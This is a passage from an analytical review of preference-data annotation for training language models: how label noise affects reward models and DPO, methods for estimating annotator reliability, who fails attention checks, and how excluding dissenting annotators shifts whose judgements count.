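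Some systematic errors do less harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on data in which annotators rate how much better one response is than another. It reports that systematically shifting these ratings left RewardBench accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original data. A shift in how people use the scale need not favour any feature of the responses, whereas the length rule gave the model a feature to learn.

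Real errors probably fall somewhere between these cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data usually depends on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If so, errors are most common on hard prompts, where a company has the fewest correct answers to offset them.

### How much noise harms the final model

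*Beyond Binary Preferences* also replaced some labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, to 0.757 when half were, and to 0.532 when all were. A random label is right about half the time, so making half the labels random reverses roughly a quarter of them. The modest loss fits the arithmetic above, since RewardBench tests only which response is better, not whether the gaps have shrunk.

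Noise can do more harm to the answers a model writes. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a variant of DPO, and measured how often an automatic judge preferred its answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, after adjusting for length. This win rate fell from 32.1% with the original labels to 25.1% with 20% of them reversed at random.

A model's accuracy on test comparisons and its win rate can move in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly raised one model's accuracy but lowered its win rate. The paper suggests that the noise kept the model from fitting weak preferences too closely. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that performance sometimes improved with added noise, and offers a similar explanation. A company that uses routing to reduce label noise by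 a few points therefore can't assume that its final model will improve, and has to test the model itself.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated annotators' reliability on two public datasets and used the estimates in training. Their method starts with a Dawid–Skene model in which each annotator can choose response A, response B or a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of three rates: how often they match the estimated answer when A is better, when B is better, and when the two are tied.

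An annotator who answers at random scores 0.33 on this scale, and one who always picks the better response but never calls a tie scores 0.67, because they get every tie wrong. The 227 annotators in MultiPref averaged 0.646, with most scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Much of the shortfall could come from ties, so this average doesn't mean that a typical annotator gets a third of clear comparisons wrong.

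A few MultiPref annotators scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. For example, an annotator with six comparisons has about two for each of the three rates, so one mismatch can lower a rate by 50 points and the overall score by 17. A company that excluded everyone below 0.4 would mostly be removing annotators it had too little data to judge.

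HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each answer's position in the record as a separate annotator. The six positions scored between 0.479 and 0.699, averaging 0.617. Huang and colleagues point out that the positions also had different scoring patterns, and conclude that they capture useful differences in annotation. But each position may combine many people, so the range doesn't show how much individual annotators differed. If the later positions were filled only when a comparison needed extra opinions, their scores would also partly reflect harder comparisons.

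The method uses the reliability estimates to replace the ordinary combined label with the most likely answer under the Dawid–Skene model, and to give comparisons more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. Under the study's formula, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

Annotators' reliability affects this weight only when they disagree. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 whether the annotators are excellent or poor, and so does a single answer. Good and bad work therefore get the same weight on expert tasks that only one person answers.

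The new labels made a bigger difference. The share of comparisons labelled as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. DPO requires a preferred response in each pair, so the researchers dropped the ties, leaving 7,424 MultiPref comparisons instead of 9,177. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref with DPO.

| Treatment of the data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
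|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combined labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary labels, without the comparisons annotators felt least sure about | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Ordinary labels with agreement weights | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| New labels with agreement weights | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from switching to the new labels, which included dropping more ties. Weighting the old labels did slightly worse than ordinary training on two of the three measures.

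The researchers tested the full method with two datasets, two language models and three training methods. It raised 32 of the 36 reported win rates and lowered the other four. They marked 15 of the gains as statistically significant, and ten of those came from SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. With SimPO on HelpSteer2, the method raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, which was still below the 31.6% the model scored before any of this training.

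These results are the most direct evidence that estimates of annotators' reliability can improve a trained model. However, they come from annotations that had already been collected, with several answers per comparison. The gains with DPO were mostly one to three points. Because a Dawid–Skene model assumes one true answer per comparison, it may treat the comparison as a tie when reliable annotators disagree because their values differ, and the trained model then learns nothing from either side.

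### Dropping the less consistent half

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences at all. People often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. The paper looks for signs of this in the PRISM ratings and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

PRISM identifies 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Only 65 of the 136 involved essentially identical replies, so some of the other differences may have been justified. In a broader count in the same paper, 55% of about 44,000 pairs were inconsistent, which suggests that the share depends heavily on which pairs count as similar.

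The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone gave different ratings to identical replies from the same model. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real opinion and 14 an opinion formed on the spot, though they acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

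For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt was repeated exactly, but Ghafouri and colleagues consider three pairs of prompts equivalent. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

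To score every PluriHarms annotator, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed.
2. For each theme with at least five prompts, they measured the variance of each annotator's ratings.
3. They drew random sets of the same size from all of that annotator's ratings and calculated the average variance.
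4. They divided the variance within the theme by the variance of the random sets.

The paper interprets a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable views about a theme, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing views. The filter divides annotators at the median ratio and keeps the more consistent half.

The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The paper's abstract says filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. If the halves were the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

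The abstract also reports that filtering reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. To get majorities, the researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 classifications (11.3%) compared with sampling from everyone, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure, although the paper doesn't explain the difference.

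Even 11% is a large change, but PluriHarms is unusually sensitive to shifts in ratings. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to come from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale, where a small shift can change the majority classification. Some classifications would also change by chance. If 60% of annotators rate a prompt above 50, the majority of a random group of five will still rate it "not harmful" about 32% of the time. Repeating the draw reduces this problem, but the paper reports no comparison with two random halves, which would show how many changes to expect without any difference in consistency.

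### Whether personal traits predict inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent annotators could be identified before they were given any work. They modelled 2,216 ratios from 97 PluriHarms annotators, with predictors that included age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and three psychological factors. None was significant at the 5% level, and an analysis of PRISM gave similar results.

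The paper concludes that simple screening by personal traits won't work. This also undermines any plan to solve the cold-start problem by predicting a new annotator's consistency from their background. The result doesn't rule out predicting consistency from an annotator's work record, which the model didn't include.

The same analysis raises a problem for routing by a single consistency score. Of the variance the traits did not explain, about 11% was between annotators, 51% was between themes and 37% was residual. The theme would therefore predict the ratio much better than the annotator's identity would, and an annotator's general score would be a poor guide to how consistently they would rate a particular kind of prompt.

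### Noise removed or opinion removed

If the less consistent half were careless, filtering would remove noise. Random ratings from 0 to 100 average 50, so carelessness would lower the average of anyone whose careful ratings average more than 50. If careful annotators average 65, someone who answered a third of the prompts at random would average 60, or 5 points lower. Carelessness could therefore explain part of the 13-point gap, but it would have to be very common to explain all of it.

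Another possible explanation is the inconsistency ratio itself. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful annotator should give different ratings to prompts on the same theme. For example, two annotators might each rate five prompts about children and five about money.

| | Ratings for children | Ratings for money | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
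| Annotator who judges by topic | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Annotator who judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |

An annotator who judges each request individually gets the ratio that the paper associates with missing preferences, although they may have read the prompts more carefully. Such annotators could also be more permissive, because they don't treat every request on a frightening topic as dangerous. Filtering them out would remove an opinion about harm and leave a dataset in which more prompts are rated harmful. Judging requests individually would also help explain why so much of the variance was between themes, since some themes probably contain a wider range of harm than others.

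Li and colleagues found that annotators with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits included. Traits therefore slightly predict how harmful someone finds the prompts, but they don't predict the inconsistency ratio.

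PluriHarms can't separate the two explanations because no annotator rated the same prompt twice. Repeating some prompts would help, as it does in telling careful dissenters from guessers. Repeated ratings in PRISM show that some ratings are unstable, but PRISM involved different people and a different task.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. This is fairly cheap, adding $250 to a $5,000 project in their example. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to notice someone who answers almost at random but, as with 20 gold tasks, too few to rank annotators precisely. They add that repeats would not reveal an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer means something else.

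The researchers didn't train a model, so neither explanation shows how filtering would affect one. They call the effect on reward models an open question.

### Routing before labelling or correcting afterwards

Instead of looking for better annotators, a developer can use a training method that allows for errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for data in which a known share ε of the labels are reversed:

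corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded order − ε × loss for the reverse order] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.2, each comparison counts 1.33 times as recorded, minus 0.33 times with the preference reversed. In the opening example, the same correction recovers the true 90% from the recorded 74%: (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

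The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With 20% of labels reversed, estimating the 90% share as precisely as with clean labels takes about six times as many comparisons. With 10% reversed, it takes about 2.6 times as many. Routing that cut the error rate from 20% to 10% would therefore help more than doubling the data. Cutting it from 10% to 8% would help as much as collecting about 19% more data, which may cost less than a routing system.

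The developer also needs to know the error rate. If the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 20%, the correction turns a recorded 82% into an impossible 103%. Using an average rate can also give wrong results. Suppose no labels are reversed on the easy half of the comparisons and 20% are reversed on the hard half. Correcting everything for the 10% average would turn a true 90% into 100% on the easy comparisons and 80% on the hard ones. Routing has an advantage here because a company can send the hard comparisons to better annotators.

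Other methods estimate which labels to trust. *PLC-DPO* (2026) calculates how likely each label is to be right, reversed or really a tie, and reports better results than rival methods when 5% to 30% of labels are reversed at random. Cho and colleagues' method changes the model slightly to weaken its preferences, then gives less weight to the comparisons where they weaken most. In their tests, these comparisons were more likely to have reversed labels. Neither method requires annotator identities, so both can work on datasets without annotator records.

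Allowing for label errors can also make training worse. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO beat the robust methods when the researchers added no noise, but the paper's own method overtook it as they added more. Cho and colleagues found that Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once at least 20% of the labels were reversed according to length.

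None of these experiments compares a robust training method with better routing on the same budget. The two could be combined, since a developer can route its hardest tasks and still correct for the errors that remain. A developer can undo filtering or another correction made after labelling, but can't recover answers from annotators who were never given the task. Ghafouri and colleagues could compare the two halves of the PluriHarms annotators only because all 100 people had rated all 150 prompts.

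## Evidence on who remains in the annotator pool and whose judgements are lost

Leaving some annotators without tasks biases the training data only if the quality scores exclude some kinds of people more than others and those people judge responses differently from the ones who stay.

Suppose a group makes up half the annotator pool, and 70% of its members would call a response harmful, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then 60% of the whole pool would call it harmful. If low scores cut the group to 40% of the pool, that figure falls to 58%. The shift of 2 points is the change in the group's share (10 points) multiplied by the difference in opinion (0.2), so there is no shift if either is zero. Researchers have measured both quantities, but mostly in separate studies of different people.

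### Who fails attention checks

No published audit appears to compare annotators' scores by age, education or ethnicity on a commercial platform. The closest evidence comes from survey research, where attention checks work much like gold tasks with very clear answers.

The largest study, *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), had a final sample of 71,922 people. Of those who reached the second attention check, 24% failed it, and the researchers excluded them. Younger people, men and people without a university-level education failed more often. The estimated odds of failing were about 2.5 times as high for a 25-year-old as for a 55-year-old in the same country. If 17% of 55-year-olds failed, for example, about 34% of 25-year-olds would.

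Mede and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that the checks worked, because earlier research had found the same groups to be less attentive. But the pattern would also appear if the question was harder for people with less schooling. Failure rates also differed by country. They were high in Brazil, India and Türkiye, and much lower in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom.

Smaller American studies only partly agree. *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health* surveyed adults of all ages. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* and *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* studied university students, who vary little in age and education.

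| Sample | Share who failed | Age | Gender | Education or income | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 countries | 24% at the second check | Younger people failed more | Men failed slightly more | Less educated people failed more | Not tested |
| US adults | 24% failed at least two of three | Younger people failed more | No clear difference | Lower income among those who failed, no clear difference in education | Not reported |
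| 407 US students | 14% failed at least one | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference by year of study | Black students failed more |
| 203 US students | 25% failed at least one of five | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not reported | Researchers excluded more Black and Middle Eastern students |

The comparisons in the last row cover everyone the researchers excluded, including a few people who gave repetitive answers or didn't finish. Only six Black students remained in the final sample of 138.

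Failing a strict rule is weaker evidence that someone wasn't reading than failing a lenient one. If everyone in the smaller student sample read carefully but slipped on about one check in 18, a quarter of them would fail at least one of the five. A platform that removes annotators after a single missed gold task therefore risks losing many careful people. Slips at that rate can't explain the result for US adults, because they would make someone fail two checks out of three less than 1% of the time. Most of the adults who failed were probably not reading.

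Attention checks may also screen people out by personality. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who repeatedly failed its checks with 919 who met all its criteria. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and conscientiousness. However, the 33 may not have read the questionnaires properly either, which could explain some of the differences. For example, answering a list of rare symptoms at random produces a middling score, which is higher than most careful people get.

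Most of this research took place in rich countries. Olamijuwon (2021), in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, surveyed people aged 18 to 24 in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and found that passing the checks was related to age and sex even within that narrow age range. The pass rates are hard to use because about half the participants reportedly passed the first check but 59% passed all of them, which is impossible if both figures describe the same people. Olamijuwon also warns that response times in African countries may depend on internet speed. A platform that flags slow work could therefore be flagging slow connections.

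One round of screening would change a pool only moderately. If half the applicants are 25 years old and half are 55, and 34% of the younger group and 17% of the older group fail, the younger group makes up 44% of those who remain. Five rounds with the same failure rates would reduce its share to 24%. That is an extreme case, because people who pass one check are more likely to pass the next.

### Two newcomers with the same test score

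A platform can also exclude people because of how others like them have performed. Appen's design, for example, fills gaps in a newcomer's record with averages for the same locale.

Suppose two newcomers each get 18 of 20 gold tasks right. Annotators in the first newcomer's locale have averaged 0.70, and those in the second's have averaged 0.80. The company counts the locale average as if it were 40 tasks that the newcomer had already done:

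first newcomer: (18 + 0.70 × 40) / 60 = 0.77

second newcomer: (18 + 0.80 × 40) / 60 = 0.83

If the company requires a score of at least 0.80, it admits only the second annotator. The first needed 20 right out of 20, while the second needed only 16. If both have a true accuracy of 90%, the first has a 12% chance of being admitted and the second has a 96% chance.

This adjustment can be statistically sound, because it corrects for luck in a short test. If the locale averages are accurate and 40 is the right weight, newcomers from these two locales who score 18 out of 20 will average about 77% and 83% on later tasks. But the averages may not measure skill. Badly translated instructions, or gold tasks that assume knowledge of another country, would lower scores across a whole locale. The company would discover this only by admitting people from that locale and checking their work.

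Giving the first newcomer another 20 gold tasks would remove much of the uncertainty. If they got 18 right again, their score would rise to exactly 0.80, and someone with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 18 right about 68% of the time. The company could instead use one average of 0.75 for both locales, which would give both newcomers a score of 0.80, but its predictions would be less accurate if the difference between the locales is real.

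### Whether the missing people would have judged differently

Two public datasets record who gave each judgement in enough detail to compare groups. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States designed to match the census. Participants talked with several chatbots and scored the replies. The ranking of the chatbots depended on which participants the researchers counted. Participants chose what to talk about, though, so part of the difference may come from the questions they asked rather than how they judged the answers.

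DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations. In its smaller part, more than 100 people in the United States rated 350 conversations. In its larger part, 60 to 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. The researchers recruited raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities so that others could study how safety judgements vary between and within groups.

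Even this many raters can't establish much about a single conversation. If 100 raters divide equally into five ethnic groups of 20, the difference between two groups' shares of "unsafe" ratings can have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a gap of 25 points could easily be due to chance. Analysts have to combine many conversations to detect group differences. An ordinary preference dataset, with three to five annotators per item, has far less information about these differences.

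Researchers have sometimes found that demographics explain very little of the variation in annotators' ratings. In the PluriHarms data, for example, annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and one trait, which divides the annotators into equal halves, explains the full 2%. The two halves' average ratings would differ by about 8.5 points. Losing one half would move the overall average by about 4 points, and reducing its share from 50% to 44% would move it by only half a point.

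Two groups can differ more on particular topics than they do on average. If one group rates insults to religion 20 points more harmful than the other does, and questions about drugs 20 points less harmful, the two could have the same overall average. Losing either group would still change the labels on both topics.

A pool can also lose a point of view without losing a demographic group. The consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested changed some of the harm classifications in PluriHarms, although personal traits didn't predict inconsistency. An audit that compared exclusion rates by age, sex and education could have missed that change.

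Survey researchers have also asked whether excluding inattentive people changes a study's conclusions. Olamijuwon reviews several studies that found it made little difference and another that found it reduced statistical noise. In the sample of 407 students, the researchers compared Cronbach's α, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, with and without those who had failed a check. For three of the four sets of questions, α was slightly higher with everyone included. For the anxiety questions, for example, it was 0.862 with everyone and 0.853 with only those who passed every check.

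This suggests that excluding people brought little benefit, but α is a weak test of attention because someone who ticks the same box for every question can look very consistent. Such studies also focus on relationships between answers, such as whether anxious people report more stress. A reward model is trained on which response annotators prefer, so a small shift in their answers that leaves those relationships intact could still reverse the label on a close comparison.

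### What disagreement means under three accounts of annotation

The purpose of annotators' answers determines whether it matters when a platform removes a careful annotator for disagreeing. Coyne gives three accounts of that purpose, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. If the answers serve as evidence, whether the removal matters also depends on whether they are evidence about a fact or about a community's views.

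| Account | What an annotator's answer is | Removing a careful annotator who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | An attempt to judge as the developer would | Acceptable if the annotator keeps departing from the developer's judgement |
| Evidence about a fact | A clue to something that is true whatever people think | Acceptable only if there is independent reason to think the annotator is often wrong |
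| Evidence about a community's views | A response to an opinion poll | Makes the poll inaccurate |
| Authority | A vote on a representative panel | Makes the panel less representative |

Under the extension account, the developer may overrule annotators because the aim is to reproduce its own judgements. Coyne accepts that this would favour annotators who are demographically similar to the developer's staff. The developer still has a practical reason to talk to dissenting annotators before removing them, because unclear guidelines may have caused the disagreement.

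When annotators judge a matter of fact, disagreement with the majority is weaker evidence of poor work, and so a weaker reason to remove an annotator, if the question is hard. Suppose three annotators independently answer a yes/no question about a drug dose and split two to one, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the dissenter has a 20% chance of being right. If each is right only 60% of the time, that chance rises to 40%.

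Some people can also recognise facts that others miss. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know. For instance, if a wheelchair user notices that a chatbot's travel advice is dangerous but four other annotators think it is fine, scoring by agreement would count the wheelchair user's judgement as a mistake.

Removing dissenters is most obviously harmful when the aim is to measure opinion. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators find a phrase offensive, and a company removes half of those 30 for disagreeing with the majority. The measured share falls from 30% to 18%. The remaining annotators will agree with one another more often, so the data will appear to have improved.

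On the authority account, annotators settle a question, somewhat as a small legislature would. Coyne argues that they can do this only as a randomly chosen or representative group, and probably only if the developer has consented to it. A single annotator has no such authority, so the objection to removing one is that it undermines the group's claim to represent the public. Annotators' answers about harm must still reflect a reasonable view of what harm is. Under any of the accounts, a platform could replace someone who answers without reading the responses, provided that the replacement came from the same population and the removed annotator's opinions played no part in the decision.

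Coyne thinks questions of fact and of community standards both require evidence, whereas a chatbot's tone is mostly the developer's choice. There is a fact about who won the 2020 US election, but deciding whether a chatbot should take a position on it requires authority, because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

A developer that wants annotators to reflect community standards undermines that aim if it removes those who disagree with its own staff. Coyne finds a milder case of conflicting aims in Anthropic's 2022 work, where the company wanted crowdworkers' own interpretations but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Unclear instructions create a similar problem. If a task asks only whether a response is harmful, one annotator may apply the company's policy and another their own view, and the platform may score their disagreement as an error.

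A shared skill score can carry the problem from one project to another. An annotator might lose points for disagreeing with one customer's policy, then not be selected for a later project meant to measure public opinion. The first customer's preferences would then have filtered the second customer's sample.

The framework also affects who is responsible for what the model does. Coyne argues that a developer that chose annotators for agreeing with its staff keeps most of this responsibility, even if it appears to share it by describing its training data as the public's judgement. These philosophical arguments don't establish how often platforms remove careful dissenters. Coyne also classified earlier projects mainly by how their developers described and justified them, which may not match what annotators experienced.

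### Quotas, random tasks and checkable questions

Quotas are the most familiar way to keep a group represented in a sample. Mede and colleagues used them to balance age and gender, then weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender and education. They set no quota for education because it would have made the survey slower and more expensive. As a result, people with a university-level education made up 59% of the sample before weighting and 28% after.

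Correcting such a large imbalance makes the results less precise. If the whole sample were a single pool and the weights corrected only for education, 100 weighted answers would contain about as much information as 71 from a representative sample. Weighting also can't represent groups missing from the sample. In Ethiopia, 0% of the weighted sample was aged 60 or over. Weighting also lets young people who passed the checks stand in for young people who failed them, which distorts the results if the two groups would answer differently.

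A demographic quota on an annotation platform would have to apply to completed tasks, not just registered annotators, because routing could still give most of the work to one group. The quota would also require the company to collect personal information that many annotators may not want to share, and it would not protect a careful dissenter whose group is otherwise well represented.

Assigning some tasks at random lowers accuracy in proportion to the share of tasks randomized. If routed work is 90% accurate and random work is 84% accurate, randomizing a tenth of tasks lowers overall accuracy to 89.4%. Randomizing that tenth does little to rebalance the data. If routing gives 2% of tasks to a group that makes up 20% of the pool, the group's share rises only to 3.8%.

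The random tasks are more useful for finding out what the routed data lack. If a tenth of 10,000 tasks were assigned at random, about 200 of those answers would come from that group. That is enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often the group prefers a certain kind of response. The company could then give the group's answers more weight or send it more work. None of the routing experiments tested this use of random assignment.

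A platform could also calculate skill scores only from questions with checkable answers. This would protect careful annotators who disagree with the majority, but it would not make scores equal across groups, since even attention checks had different failure rates by age, education and ethnicity. Someone who answers factual questions well may be a poor judge of tone or harm, so the platform would have to test whether one ability predicts the other. Experts would also need to write new questions as annotators learned the old ones.

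### Choosing whose judgements count

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets a developer collect labels first and decide afterwards whose judgements count. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six people from one group and six from another, and the system combines the predicted answers of annotators who fit that description.

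Suppose 20% of a large group and 80% of a small one would call a comment toxic. If the large group supplied 90% of the labels, 26% of all labels would be "toxic", and an ordinary classifier would call the comment acceptable. A jury drawn equally from both groups would be split 50–50. In Gordon and colleagues' evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

Coyne treats this as an example of the authority account, because the developer has to decide who should have a say. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that properly counting labels from outside the majority lowers a classifier's measured performance, since no single answer can satisfy people who disagree. Jury learning also depends on who is in the dataset, and it has no data on people the platform screened out. It can give a small group more influence, but if only three of its members ever received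 tasks, it will model the whole group on those three people's personal habits.

Another method, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), gives priority during training to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. This could help a group that the majority usually outvotes. But a model can also fit a group badly because the group's labels are noisy, in which case the method would give errors more influence.

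A company that selects annotators for variety has to decide whether it wants a diverse pool, which includes a wide range of people, or a representative one, which includes each group in proportion to its share of the population. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 50 has about a 36% chance of including none of its members. A company looking for harms that only this group would notice should recruit several of its members. If the company wants to estimate public opinion, it can still recruit several, but it should then reduce their combined weight to 2%.

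Van der Meer and colleagues found that their method of choosing annotators for varied perspectives used annotations more efficiently, but its success depended on having a large and varied pool to choose from. A platform that screens people for agreement first may no longer have such a pool.

Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgement separately, each with its own rules for selecting annotators, checking their work and combining their answers. A platform could then score annotators by accuracy on medical facts and by agreement with the customer on tone, without using either score to decide who takes part in an opinion survey. This takes more computing and administration. It also leaves open how much each kind of judgement should count when, for example, the most helpful response is also the most likely to cause harm.

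A related approach, Collective Constitutional AI, has a representative group choose principles and a language model apply them. If human annotators applied the principles instead, scoring them by agreement would be easier to justify, because their job would be to extend the group's judgement rather than give their own. However, the group can't anticipate every case, and annotators would still have to interpret the principles where they conflict.
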